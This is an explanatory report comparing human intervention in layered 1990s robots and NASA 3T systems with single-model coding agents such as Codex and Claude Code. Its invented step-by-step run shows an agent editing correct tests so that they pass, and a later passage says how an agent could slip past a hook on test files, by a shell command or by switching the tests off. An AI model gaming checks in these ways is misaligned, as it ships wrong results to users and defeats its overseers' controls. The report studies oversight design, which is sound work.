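# Human intervention when one language model both plans and acts: where the comparison with layered robots fails

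## Robot layers, language-model agents and the meaning of an intervention point

Human intervention in an autonomous system means that a person inspects, changes or stops what the system would otherwise do next. Many mobile robots of the 1990s allowed this at several points. Their builders wrote the control software as three separate programs: a planner that searched for a plan, a sequencer that selected the next behaviour, and a controller that connected the sensors to the motors. The programs ran at different speeds and exchanged defined messages, so a person could read a message sent between programs or replace it with a different one. In this report, "layered robot" means a robot built this way.

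A language-model agent usually has no such division. One model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes the subgoals, the plan and the commands as text, and ordinary software carries out the commands. A person could intervene in a layered robot at several places. To work out which of those places exist in a language-model agent, we need to know why robot builders separated the layers and what makes intervention at a given place effective.

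### Three layers and what each one remembers

In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), Erann Gat asked why at least three research groups had independently arrived at much the same structure. Gat worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and had designed one of the versions. The answer starts from two older ways of building a robot, which failed in opposite ways.

Until about 1985, most researchers had the robot build a model of the world from its sensors, compute a plan from the model and then carry out the plan. The world could change during planning, or a step could turn out differently from what the planner had predicted, and the robot would go on with the remaining steps anyway. Gat calls the symptom "running researcher syndrome" because somebody has to chase the robot and press the emergency stop. Rodney Brooks, whose subsumption architecture appeared in 1986, did away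 with plans and let the robot respond directly to its sensors. Those robots were quick, but sonar can miss a wall when the sound glances off it, and a robot with no memory of the wall may drive into it.

Gat treats both problems as problems with stored information, or state. A robot that stores a lot can act on outdated information, while one that stores nothing depends entirely on unreliable sensors. The three-layer design therefore sorts algorithms by the kind of state they keep.

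The controller stores little or no memory, and anything it does store should soon expire. It runs feedback loops for tasks such as following a wall or passing through a doorway, and each iteration has to finish within a short, fixed time. Gat also asks that the controller's algorithms detect their own failures, since no real robot avoids failure altogether and the layers above can recover only from failures reported to them.

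The sequencer stores information about the past, such as which doors the robot has already tried. It selects the behaviour that the controller should run now and supplies the parameters. It does not search through possible futures, because searching takes too long. The planner, which Gat calls the "deliberator", does that searching, and its state consists of predictions. The robot may switch behaviours several times while the planner computes a single answer.

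Alfred, a robot entered in a 1993 contest, used all three layers. The organisers put it in a maze and gave it a complete map, but not its starting position. The controller followed the walls, the sequencer recorded the turns, and the planner compared the record with the map until only one position fitted. The controller ran on a computer board in the robot's body, while the sequencer and planner ran on a laptop mounted on top. A serial cable joined the two machines, so a person could have cut the controller off from the other two layers by unplugging the cable.

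Layers can exchange very little information across a boundary like that. *Hierarchical Control*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a delivery robot whose top layer holds a list of named places. The top layer looks up the coordinates of the next place and sends them to the middle layer, along with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer heads for the coordinates, turns left when the robot's whisker touches an obstacle, and reports back when the robot has arrived or the steps have run out. Neither the place names are available to the middle layer nor the steering to the top layer. A person could therefore redirect the robot by sending different coordinates, without changing how the middle layer runs. Two NASA systems use this property to let a person take over from a layer.

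The layers also differ in speed by orders of magnitude. Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, in *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent Reactive Agents* (1997), describe 3T, a three-layer system that Gat helped to develop. Its bottom layer cycles in milliseconds, its sequencer in tenths of a second and its planner in seconds to tens of seconds. Bonasso and colleagues conclude that a routine belongs in the sequencer or the planner if a human operator will need to modify it while the robot is running. Both interpret descriptions that people can edit, whereas the bottom layer typically runs code compiled beforehand.

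### When a planner needs no layers beneath it

Gat acknowledges that the guidelines came from observing which algorithms worked on robots and what the robots' surroundings were like, not from theory. Alfred's design broke them. Under the guidelines, its response to a collision belonged in the sequencer. But Alfred detected collisions from its motor current, and by the time the current showed a collision, the drive mechanism was already under stress. The code for backing off therefore went into the controller, where it could run immediately.

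"Fast" and "slow" are also relative. Gat measured both against the rate at which the environment changes, and accepted that the controller could contain the planner if the environment changed slowly enough or the planner ran fast enough. This would mean returning to the older scheme of sensing, planning and acting in turn. Gat offered the idea only as a point of principle, since nobody had managed to build planners fast enough for realistic environments.

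A coding agent can meet Gat's condition even with a slow model, because the files it works on mostly stay the same until it issues a command. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes this synchronous setting, in which the environment waits while the agent reasons, as a good fit for coding and most computer use. For environments that keep changing, researchers have gone back to dividing the work, as robot builders did in the 1990s. The agents in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) have a planning thread, which reasons across many time steps, and a reactive thread, which must produce an action before each step ends. Giving the reactive thread more time makes the agent more adaptive but leaves it less of the planning thread's reasoning to use.

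All this fits Gat's concession, although Gat was writing about robots with sonar, and extending it to software agents is an inference. Gat separated the layers because state goes stale and planning is slow. People could read and replace the messages between layers largely because the layers were already separate. If the inference is right, the engineering reason for separating them disappears when the environment doesn't change during planning, and supervisors lose this access unless somebody has another reason to keep it.

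Running everything through one mechanism is an old idea. Bonasso and colleagues say that Soar, a general reasoning system that researchers later adapted to robots, collapses the capabilities of 3T into a single mechanism. Language-model agents differ in that their single mechanism reads and writes ordinary language.

### The agent loop

A single-model agent is a program in which one language model writes the subgoals, the plan and the tool calls from one context. The context is the text the model reads before it writes its next output: instructions, plan, earlier steps and the results of earlier commands. A tool call is a structured request by the model, such as a request to run a shell command or open a file. The model cannot carry out the request itself, so the harness does. The harness is the ordinary software around the model, which also assembles the context and shows prompts to the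 user.

In its simplest form the agent works like this:

1. The harness sends the context to the model.
2. The model writes some reasoning and a tool call.
3. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the context.
4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an answer with no tool call in it.

In an example from *Agent loop*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, a user asks for some failing tests to be fixed. The model first requests a test run, and the harness returns three failures. The model then requests to read two files, followed by an edit and another test run. All the tests pass, and the model writes a closing message. Nothing in the sequence marks where planning stopped and acting began. Anthropic divides the work into gathering context, acting and checking the results, and its *How Claude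 Code works* adds that these phases "blend together".

The loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". *ReAct* starts with an agent that, at step *t*, has a context *c*ₜ made up of its observations and actions so far, and picks its next action from a set *A*. The method enlarges this set to *Â* = *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L* is a "thought", for instance a sentence about where to look for a lamp. A thought doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. Its only effect is to extend the context to *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, *â*ₜ), which the model reads before writing what comes next.

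The thoughts in ReAct cover work that a layered robot divides between separate programs. Yao and colleagues list thoughts that split a goal into parts and make a plan, as a planner would, and thoughts that track progress and move on to the next item, as a sequencer would. ReAct puts both kinds in the same running text as the action. In their main experiments, Yao and colleagues did no extra training and gave PaLM-540B, a large Google model, a few worked examples. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the model succeeded in 71% of games with the best ReAct prompt, against 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. The loop became popular, but whether the thoughts explain its performance is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test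 problems, and finds that mixing reasoning with action was not the cause.

One of Yao and colleagues' ALFWorld runs failed because the model had written a false statement in one of its thoughts. A person deleted the statement and added some hints to a later thought, and the run succeeded. Correcting the game by hand would have meant typing tens of actions. In a layered robot, the person would first have had to work out which layer held the mistake, then express the correction in that layer's format, such as coordinates or a new planning rule. With the single model, plain words were enough, and they would also have been enough to correct a wrong goal or next step. This is a single demonstration, and Yao and colleagues left systematic study to later work, but being correctable in plain words is a real advantage of the single model, and the layered robots had nothing quite like it.

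Current agents keep the loop but change much of what surrounds it. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness gives the model a list of formally described tools, and the model returns its calls as structured data. The model updates its plan with one of these tools, calling `update_plan` with a new version of its task list much as it would call the shell. The model's reasoning has become harder to reach, because Codex receives a readable summary and an encrypted version of it and passes both back to the model at the next step. A user of Codex therefore cannot rewrite a thought in place the way Yao's colleagues did, and can only add a message disagreeing with it.

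Runs have also grown much longer. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls for one request, enough to exceed the amount of text the model can accept. The harness then replaces older parts of the context with a shorter version, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that such a summary may drop specific instructions from early in the conversation, and advises users to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness adds to every request.

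### Four conditions for an intervention point

An intervention point is a place in a system's operation where a person can inspect, change or stop what happens next. Plenty of places look like that. The following test sorts the ones that work from the ones that don't:

- The point is separate: something crosses a boundary there, from one program to another or from a machine to a person.
- It is readable: the person can tell from what crosses what is about to happen.
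- It is timely: the person has time to act before the effect.
- It is binding: whatever follows must use what the person leaves there.

The four conditions are this reference's own device, and none of the works named above proposes them.

A bank transfer meets all four conditions. The banking app shows the recipient and the amount, then waits. If the customer corrects the amount, the bank sends the corrected sum, because it takes the figure only from that form. A taxi passenger might see the driver's route on the dashboard screen several minutes before the turning and ask for the bridge instead of the tunnel. The request passes from one person to another, the map is easy to read and there is plenty of time, but the driver can still take the tunnel. The last condition is easy to overlook because most drivers will take the bridge, and an instruction that people usually follow looks binding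 until somebody ignores it.

The delivery robot's coordinates pass the test. One layer passes them to another, anybody with a map can read them, the drive takes a while, and the middle layer has no other source for its destination. The lowest-level commands in a robot like 3T are worse intervention points because nobody can approve a command every few milliseconds. Layered robots had poor intervention points as well as good ones, and leaving out the poor ones will make the comparison unfair to the newer systems.

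In the basic agent loop, the only boundary is between the model and the harness. The model sends tool calls and messages across it and receives results and new instructions. A subgoal that the model writes while reasoning does not cross this boundary before the model acts on it. In Codex, the model does send its plan to the harness, through `update_plan`, but it still writes the next shell command from the whole context, of which the plan is one part.

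The tool call is a better candidate for an intervention point. The model outputs it as a distinct object, which the harness can hold for as long as a person needs. Programmers can also attach hooks, pieces of ordinary code that run outside the context and can block a call before the harness runs it, whatever the context contains. When a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A refusal therefore stops only that call, and the model can still propose another way to reach the same end.

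## Two NASA systems in which a person could replace any layer

In two systems of the late 1990s, engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston let a person take over the work of a whole layer for a while, with the other layers still running, and then give it back to the software. This gave people much more control than blocking a tool call, which is only a veto. Both systems ran on 3T. One moved oxygen and carbon dioxide around a sealed habitat with four people inside, and the other was a robot arm that serviced a small experiment bay.

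In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) wanted people to be able to change a system's degree of automation while it was running, which they called "adjustable autonomy". Many automatic systems make the user choose either manual or automatic mode for everything. With adjustable autonomy, an astronaut might take over a Mars rover's camera while the rover kept driving itself.

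### The gas-transfer controller

For the habitat test, four people lived in a closed chamber for 91 days in the autumn of 1997. Wheat in a second chamber absorbed carbon dioxide and produced enough oxygen for one of them, while physical and chemical equipment regenerated the air for the other three. An incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days, which used oxygen and produced more carbon dioxide for the wheat. The 3T software had to move the two gases among the chambers, an airlock and several storage tanks to keep the crew and the plants healthy.

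The planner allocated shared resources. It decided how to store and use oxygen, which both the crew and the incinerator needed, and scheduled the airlock for planting, harvesting and incineration. The sequencer directed the flow of gas to keep the oxygen and carbon dioxide in the plant chamber at the right concentrations, and it ran recovery procedures when something went wrong. The controller, which 3T's designers call the skill manager, connected the software to the hardware and recorded the data.

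Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues explain in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* (2002) that each task in the plan corresponded to one top-level task in the sequencer, and each of the sequencer's basic actions to one skill in the controller. A person who could supply the right task or action could therefore replace the layer that normally supplied it.

An engineer could replace the planner by choosing the control strategy, or the sequencer by putting the control actions in order by hand. Sequencing by hand let engineers try new tactics during the test, such as switching off the automatic control of one gas, rerouting its flow themselves and then switching the control back on. In the bottom layer, they could activate individual skills and change the setpoints (target values, such as a gas concentration) without stopping the program. They could also take a sensor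 out of the control loop to calibrate it, and the software adjusted to running without it. When no sensor could supply a measurement, the software prompted the engineers for laboratory results.

Replaceable layers also helped during construction, because the team could connect the skill manager first and add the higher layers later. In a later 3T system, people did the top layer's work for much longer. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Thronesbery (2003), in *Intelligent Control of A Water Recovery System*, describe software that ran a waste water purification system around the clock for sixteen months. The engineers running that test supplied most of the top-level control, and the two lower layers did the rest.

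### Manual commands and the engineers' hours

Taking over a layer is of little use if another part of the software undoes the change. For example, if an engineer closes a valve while an automatic procedure is still raising the oxygen level, the procedure may reopen the valve on its next pass. The gas-transfer software avoided such conflicts with a setting for manual or automatic control, and it did not overwrite the engineer's commands while the setting was manual. Engineers also sent those commands through the control software, so the program that might have interfered with them also carried them out.

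Engineers could suspend anything from a single procedure to all automatic commands for a subsystem. One reason was safety, since the system might otherwise inject carbon dioxide while people were in the plant chamber. Monitoring continued because the monitoring software ran separately from the software that issued commands (Schreckenghost, 1999, *Human Interaction with Control Software Supporting Adjustable Autonomy*). Engineers working by hand still got warnings, and the system recorded their changes.

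The controller ran day and night for 73 days, between 6 October and 19 December. In previous tests, engineers had spent at least 16 hours a day at the life support workstation, in two eight-hour shifts. With the controller, gas transfer took six to eight hours a week, plus six hours for each incineration and three for each planting and harvest. With an incineration every four days, the total comes to roughly 18 to 20 hours a week, against at least 112 before, a cut of more than four-fifths. The comparison is loose because the earlier tests had different set-ups (in 1995, one man spent fifteen days in an airlock connected to the wheat) and the 16 hours covered the life support workstation as a whole.

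Much of the remaining work was routine. Engineers calibrated sensors, restarted the incinerator's software before each burn and copied data logs to a central computer three times a week. They also tuned the control strategies, since nobody had run biological air regeneration for so long before. When the wheat lost nutrients and part of the crop died, people had to plant more and adjust the nutrient balance by hand.

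Schreckenghost and colleagues noted that the saving had a drawback, because an engineer who rarely touches the controls may not know what the system is currently doing and may lose the skills needed in an emergency through lack of practice. Their engineers checked on the system three or four times a day to keep up. Being able to take over a layer is less useful to someone who must first work out what that layer has been doing.

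### The TaskBoard and its question before each action

The robot arm's job was closer to that of a present-day agent because it was a long series of separate actions. *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control* (Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues, 1999) describes how the arm maintained an experiment bay called the TaskBoard. It undid two bolts, lifted off a cover, replaced a battery, tightened two more bolts and held up any crystals that had turned green. The researchers chose the task so that the robot could not finish it alone. Only a person could remove the heat-shielding blanket over the bay, and a human expert had to decide whether each green crystal should be put back or replaced.

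By default the arm was semi-autonomous. Whenever the sequencer reached a basic action, such as moving the arm or closing the gripper, it put a question to the user, who could give one of four answers:

- The robot does this action.
- The person does this action.
- The person takes over completely and operates the arm remotely.
- The robot does everything that remains, with no further questions.

The first two answers apply to a single action and the last two to everything after it, but the user could change the setting again at any time.

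The four all determine who will act if the action goes ahead, so none of them is a plain refusal. A user who objected to the action itself had other means, such as the manual control button, which made the sequencer safely stop whatever it was doing and switch on the skills for remote operation. The user then moved a wireframe model of the arm on the screen and sent the new position to the real arm. Even then, the software kept the arm within its joint limits.

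Being asked a question before every small movement soon becomes tedious, and approval prompts in coding agents have the same problem. Some of the same engineers had run into it in an earlier project. In *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues (1997) concluded that users needed to be able to release whole groups of tasks at once and set breakpoints where the questions would resume. Similarly, if a plan in the TaskBoard software assigned a larger task to a person, that person received all the basic actions within it without separate questions.

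After the user chose the tasks, the planner displayed a plan that gave each one a start time, an end time and a person or robot to do it. Before anything moved, the user could edit the times or swap the robot for a person and then click "Replan". The planner treated the edits as new constraints and displayed a new plan, and this repeated until the user was satisfied. The planner was also supposed to accept changes during execution. It followed the user's wishes as far as possible but would not break the safety constraints that the programmers had fixed in advance.

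While the arm worked, a checklist showed what the sequencer was doing. Each line named an action, who was responsible for it and whether it was pending, running, successful or failed. The checklist also showed the values the action should produce and the values the sensors had measured. If the two agreed, the action had worked. For example, the gripper closed until its contact switches touched, and the software then compared the width of the gripper with the width of the battery handle. If the widths differed, the gripper had missed, and the sequencer tried again. A supervisor could see the mismatch on the checklist without reading any code, but could not tell from a successful grasp whether the robot should be changing the battery at all.

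### Giving control back to the robot

Handback, the return of control to the machine after a person has done part of the task, can be riskier than taking over because the robot's stored picture of the world dates from before the person acted. Kortenkamp and colleagues (1997) give the example of a person who forgets to secure a fastener that the robot's next step depends on. They suspect that more often the person will leave a tool at a slightly different angle from the one used by the robot's software.

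The first remedy was to keep the robot's monitoring on while the person worked. In 3T, the skills that act and the skills that watch for a result are separate, so the sequencer can start the watching skill and leave the acting to a person. In one example, set in a simulated space station, the user wanted to pick up a light with the robot's left arm but commanded the right arm by mistake, and it picked up a fire extinguisher. The sequencer was watching for a grasp by the left arm, so it waited. The user noticed and gave the command to the left arm, and the robot then took over and stowed the light in a pouch.

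That left the right arm holding a fire extinguisher. The sequencer had this fact in its memory because the programmers had added a visual check of the other arms to the routine for grasps made by a person. The user told the robot to empty the hand, and it put the extinguisher away. This recovery worked only because a programmer had foreseen that somebody might use the wrong arm. Kortenkamp and colleagues acknowledge that whoever wrote the routines had to foresee such errors.

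For the TaskBoard, the engineers wrote a routine that locates a single object again just before the robot needs it. In the first phase of the arm project they had tried scanning the whole work area periodically with the cameras, and found that this could be slow and expensive. The sequencer runs the routine when it has not updated the object's position for a while, or when an action fails, possibly because the object has moved. A person can therefore push a battery to one side without causing much trouble.

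The routine corrects information about where things are and, for some objects, whether they are working. It would not detect a loose fastener unless somebody had written a check for one. The 1997 work concludes that, for changes no sensor can detect, the person must be able to correct the sequencer's memory directly when control changes hands. Schreckenghost's interface allowed such corrections, but they depended on the person realising that the robot needed to know.

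### Bonasso's rule

Peter Bonasso, who worked on both systems, concluded from about five years of such projects that designers should build the machine and its control software for full autonomy, then relax the autonomy at each layer, starting with the highest.

The wrong-arm episode helps to explain why a system meant to keep people involved would start from an architecture designed for autonomy. A robot that works alone needs a test for the success of every action, and the same test can track whether a person has done that action. Kortenkamp and colleagues give this as their reason for the choice. An engineer who began with a remote-controlled arm would not have needed such tests and would have had to add them later.

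Starting at the top also makes sense, though this explanation is an inference. A person who replaces the planner supplies a goal or a strategy now and then while all the software below still works, whereas a person who replaces the controller has to steer joints. The water system had engineers at the top and software underneath, and the gas-transfer team connected the lowest layer first, so in both cases people worked above layers they could already rely on.

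### The four conditions applied

Both systems had clearly separate layers that exchanged defined messages. Engineers on the water project could run the sequencer on a laptop with simulated skills before the hardware existed. A person could send commands at the same boundary as the software.

Separate layers give a supervisor something to read, but somebody still has to make it understandable. Schreckenghost reports that the team learned during the habitat test that it had to modify the control software to export its actions and their intended effects. The engineers began building a fourth "interaction layer" for this purpose. Part of the problem was vocabulary, since the software might use `v0102` for what an engineer would call "the blower valve". Hardware could also make it hard to see what was happening. For the water system, the manager chose cheaper pumps that gave no speed signal, and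 the control engineer warned that nobody would know for three to five minutes whether a pump had responded to a command.

The sequencer waited for an answer to the TaskBoard question, so a person had time to respond. People generally had time to respond to changes in gas concentrations too, because life support systems react slowly and indirectly to most commands. Where a change could endanger the crew quickly, the engineers left the response to fast control loops. As in any robot of this kind, the controller's cycles were too fast for a person to approve each one, but a person could still take over from the skills or change their settings.

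The two systems did best on the last condition, that a person's intervention be binding. When a person took over a layer, the layer below had no competing source of instructions. Most exceptions were deliberate, such as the arm's joint limits and the planner's safety constraints. A setpoint changed by hand might not last, because the planner could write to the same value, and did so for the airlock at each incineration. To keep a value in place, an engineer may also have had to suspend the automatic control.

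A 3T sequencer can also work around a failed action by trying other methods for the same task, much as a language model may do after a rejected tool call. If none of them works, the planner may build a new plan. But the sequencer takes its methods from a library that engineers wrote in advance, and the planner builds its plans from the top-level routines in that library. A supervisor can read the library before the robot starts, which nobody can do with the commands a language model might write next.

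### How far the evidence goes

The engineers who built these systems also wrote the accounts of them, and they measured little. The working hours from the habitat test are the best figures available, and they show that the software reduced routine work. They don't show whether people intervened at the right moments or made better decisions because they could choose a layer. Kortenkamp and colleagues explain how the TaskBoard task runs but report no success rates, timings or comparison with a simpler interface. The range of work was also narrow, covering one habitat, a water plant and an experiment bay, and every routine was written for the specific equipment.

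Kortenkamp and colleagues designed the arm's interface assuming that its users would receive a lot of training in the interface, the arm and the tasks. A trained operator can choose sensibly between commanding a skill and changing the plan. Somebody who asks a coding agent to fix a test has usually had no such training, so these systems show what layers make possible for experts but are much weaker evidence of how layers would help other users.

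The gas-transfer software could avoid interfering with one engineer, but in 2002 Schreckenghost and colleagues still listed conflicts between several human commanders as a problem to solve. They had done only preliminary work on software to decide who had authority at a given moment.

In practice the layers were also less cleanly separated than in the diagrams. The builders of Alfred, the maze robot, put both its collision response and its wandering routine in the controller, against the guidelines. The wandering routine stored how widely the robot had been turning in search of a way out, and according to Gat that kind of memory belonged in the sequencer. A person who took over Alfred's sequencer could have told the robot when to wander, but the controller would still have determined the turns and backed the robot away from anything it hit.

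## A coding agent's run, traced step by step

A coding agent has no sequencer or controller for a person to take over, but something still has to do the work of all three layers. The run below is invented to show where that work happens. An online shop's software has 40 automatic tests. Two of them fail, and a user asks an agent to make them pass.

Each step adds text to the end of the context without changing the earlier text, so the context after any step is that row and all the rows above it. Codex works the same way. Bolin notes that each new prompt starts with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets OpenAI's servers reuse earlier computation.

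| Step | What the step adds to the context | Robot layer that would do this work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Standing instructions, a list of tools, the working folder and the request to make the failing tests pass | None: the user gives the planner a goal |
| 1 | A plan: run the tests, find the cause, fix the code, run the tests again | Planner |
| 2 | A call to run the tests. Result: two fail, because the shop rounds 2.345 to 2.34 and the tests expect 2.35 | Sequencer for the choice of command; the result is a sensor reading |
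| 3 | A note that the tests have run, then a call to open `prices.py`. Result: the text of the file | Sequencer |
| 4 | A call that replaces one line of `prices.py` so that halves round up. Result: file saved | Controller for the exact edit |
| 5 | A call to run the tests. Result: the two tests pass, but three invoice tests now fail | Sequencer; the result is a sensor reading |
| 6 | Reasoning that the two tests must be out of date and that changing them is safer, then a call to restore the old line | Planner for the reasoning, controller for the edit |
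| 7 | A new plan: change the values that the two tests expect, run the tests again | Planner |

The right-hand column is only a rough match. The run has no feedback loop, so the closest thing to a controller's work is the exact wording of an edit. The delivery robot's top layer had no access to the steering, but here the model writes both the plan and the exact text that replaces a line of code. At step 6, it writes a change of strategy and an edit in a single output.

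The run also goes wrong at step 6. The shop is supposed to round halves up, so the two tests were right. The invoice tests failed because the invoice code contained an old workaround for the faulty rounding. The agent should have removed that workaround. Changing the two tests would satisfy the request as the user worded it but leave customers with the wrong prices.

### Why a new plan can lead to the old action

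Suppose the user sees the plan to change the tests and replaces it with a better one: correct `prices.py`, remove the workaround from the invoice code and run the tests. Whether the agent then acts differently depends on how it arrives at its next action.

In a layered robot, the action *a* is a function of the plan and the state:

*a* = *E*(*p*, *s*)

Here *E* stands for the layers that carry out the plan, *p* for the plan and *s* for the sensed state, including the sequencer's memory of what it has already tried. The planner can affect the action *a* only through *p*. Alfred's planner, for example, found paths through the maze by exhaustive search. If a person had replaced its path with a longer one, the sequencer would have had no information favoring the shorter path, because only the planner compared paths. Once we know the plan and the state, the planner's reasoning *r* adds no information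 about the action: P(*a* | *p*, *s*, *r*) = P(*a* | *p*, *s*).

A person who replaces *p* replaces everything the planner contributed to the action, but doesn't gain complete control of the robot. The sequencer may still choose a poor way round an obstacle, and the planner may later overwrite the person's plan with a new one. In Gat's design the sequencer decides when to consult the planner, so *p* may be only the answer to one question.

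In a single-model agent, the model draws the action from a probability distribution:

*a* ~ *M*(*g*, *r*, *p*, *h*)

The distribution depends on the goal *g*, the reasoning so far *r*, the plan *p* and the history *h* of calls and results. If the user replaces *p* with *p*′, the next action comes from *M*(*g*, *r*, *p*′, *h*). The goal is still only to make the tests pass. The reasoning still includes the claim that the two tests are out of date, and the history still shows that an attempt to correct the function broke three other tests. The reasoning and history both make the model more likely to edit the tests, even with the new plan in its input.

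Here is one way this could turn out, using invented numbers. Suppose the model will either edit the tests or correct the code, and each part of the context multiplies the odds that it edits the tests. The goal fits both actions equally well, so its factor is 1. The reasoning multiplies the odds by 3, the history by 2 and the old plan by 4. The new plan favours correcting the code as strongly as the old one favoured editing the tests, so its factor is ¼.

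| What the user does | Odds of editing the tests | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 to 1 | 96% |
| Replaces the plan | 3 × 2 × ¼ = 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Replaces the plan and removes the reasoning | 2 × ¼ = 0.5 to 1 | 33% |
| Replaces the plan and removes the reasoning and the history | ¼ = 0.25 to 1 | 20% |

Replacing the plan divides the odds that the agent will edit the tests by sixteen, but the agent is still more likely than not to edit them. With other numbers, the new plan could easily make the edit unlikely. Real contexts don't divide into independent factors, and measuring the true size of the effect requires experiments, which researchers have run on robots controlled by one model. The example only shows that a plan can matter a great deal without determining the action.

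A Codex user can't even make the clean replacement in the table's second row, because a new message leaves the old plan and the encrypted reasoning in the context.

### No program carries out the plan

A robot's sequencer takes its tasks from the plan, but no program in Codex does this. In AGCodex, a published variant of Codex, the file *plan_tool.rs* contains the code that runs when the model calls `update_plan`. This code checks the plan's format, passes the plan on for display and returns "Plan updated" to the model. A programmer wrote in a comment in the file that the function "doesn't do anything useful" except give the model a structured way to record a plan that other software can show.

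*Initial planning tool (#1753)*, the change that added the tool to Codex, also added instructions for the model to keep exactly one step in progress until the work was finished and to include an explanation if the plan needed to change. The AGCodex code enforces neither rule. A plan with three steps in progress, or one that completely changed strategy without an explanation, would get the same reply as any other.

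Other software handles plans similarly. Under the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to text editors, the agent can send plans to the editor but not receive them from it, and each update replaces the previous one. The editor can display a plan, but a user who disagrees with it has to reply in an ordinary message.

Codex may not keep a structured plan. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In* (2026), an article on his own site, OpenAI turned `update_plan` off by default at the end of August 2026, and the agent can pursue a goal without it. A plan the user approved beforehand stays on the screen unchanged while the agent works. Vaughan also reports that when developers connected Codex to an outside task tracker such as Linear, the model sometimes updated one list and sometimes the other, until the two disagreed. He doesn't give figures for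 how often this happened. A robot whose sequencer received two conflicting plans would need a rule for choosing between them, but the coding agent apparently did not, because neither list controlled it.

Written plans can still be very useful, because a user who reads one before a long run starts may well spot a misunderstanding before it does any damage. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes detailed plan files that can be checked in this way, and a file much like the published example enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt. Of the four conditions, such a plan can be readable and timely, but it isn't binding.

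### The outside world receives only the tool call

Once the model has written a call, the probabilities behind it no longer matter. The model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. Let *w* be the state of the outside world, such as files, databases and accounts. Leaving aside changes that other people make:

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *W*(*w*ₜ, *F*(*a*))

*F* is whatever the harness does to the call before running it, and *W* is the effect of running it. The goal, reasoning, plan and history can affect the world only through *a*, just as a robot's planner can affect the action only through *p*. Whoever controls *F* therefore decides what happens with that call, regardless of the model's plan.

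*F* can change a call as well as block it. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* includes a hook that puts `/sandbox` in front of every path the model tries to write to, so the new file ends up in a separate folder. If several hooks or rules disagree, a refusal overrides the others. The shop could use a hook to refuse every edit to a file in the tests folder. A refused edit would leave the file unchanged, whether the model had been 96% or 20% likely to try it.

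A hook can also replace a command's output before the model reads it. This alters *h*, so it has the same weakness as a new plan. The model may still draw the wrong conclusion from the altered output.

A hook protects the tests only if it covers every way of changing them. The hooks in Anthropic's examples match the tools for writing and editing files. A hook that matches only those tools would not run if the model made the same change with a shell command. The model could also leave the test files alone and change a setting so that the two tests no longer run.

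Control of *F* also depends on who runs the tool. Anthropic runs web searches on its own servers, and a search has usually finished by the time the customer's program receives any record of it. Codex's sandbox, which limits access to files and the network, covers only the shell tool supplied with Codex. Bolin notes that tools from other sources must enforce their own limits.

### Twenty minutes of work and fifty minutes of review

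If the tool call is the boundary that actually constrains the agent, a person could review every call, but the run would take much longer. Suppose a run has 200 calls, and the model and the harness take 6 seconds per call. Without review, the agent finishes in 20 minutes. A person who spends 15 seconds on each call adds 50 minutes, because the agent waits during the reviews, so the run takes 70 minutes. The times are invented, but 200 calls is realistic, since Bolin mentions hundreds in a single turn.

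Layered robots had this problem in the controller but not in the much slower planner. A person who read only the planner's output would have seen every new plan and skipped nearly everything else.

Suppose the coding agent changes strategy six times in its 200 calls. A person could review those six changes in 90 seconds, but nothing in the stream of calls marks them. The edit that restores the old line at step 6 has the same format as the edit that corrected it at step 4, and the model takes about as long to write it. Reading every tenth call would take five minutes and have only a one-in-ten chance of catching any particular change.

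The plan tool is the closest thing to a marker, but the model decides when to call it. In the shop, the model changes strategy at step 6 and updates the plan at step 7. It could have edited the tests first and updated the plan afterwards, or not at all. A harness can select calls by tool or by folder and stop at an edit to the tests, but this helps only if someone has worked out beforehand that such edits deserve attention.

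However, waiting causes fewer problems for a coding agent than for a robot in a busy corridor, because the shop's files normally stay the same while a person considers a call.

### One sentence can correct the goal, the plan and the action

Old reasoning can affect new actions because they share a context, but this also lets a person correct everything in one place. The user could write, "The tests are right, so leave them alone and fix the code," instead of editing the plan.

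In Claude Code, the user can send the agent a message without stopping it. According to Anthropic, if tool calls are running, the model reads the message when they finish and adjusts before its next step. In more urgent cases, the user can press Esc to cancel the running call, and the agent then waits for instructions.

The sentence adds to the goal, because passing the tests is no longer enough. It also contradicts the reasoning about outdated tests, replaces the plan to change them and rules out the edit the agent was about to make. The user doesn't have to know which of these contained the mistake, or even have read the reasoning. A comparable correction to the TaskBoard arm might have required editing the plan, having the planner compute a new one and pressing the manual control button to stop the current action.

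In the invented numbers, the sentence lowers the odds of editing the tests more than the new plan does because it changes every factor. Suppose the revised goal multiplies those odds by 1/10. The reasoning and history no longer favour the edit, so their factors fall to 1, and the model writes a new plan with a factor of ¼. The odds are then 1 to 40, a probability of about 2%. Codex also gives each item in the context a role, which indicates how much weight the item should have. A user's messages rank above the model's own, but the model still has to apply that ranking itself.

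Plain language also lets the model ask for a correction. GitHub (2026) describes a planning mode for Copilot's command-line agent in which the model asks about scope and confirms its assumptions before writing code. In the shop, asking whether the tests were right would have prevented the mistake.

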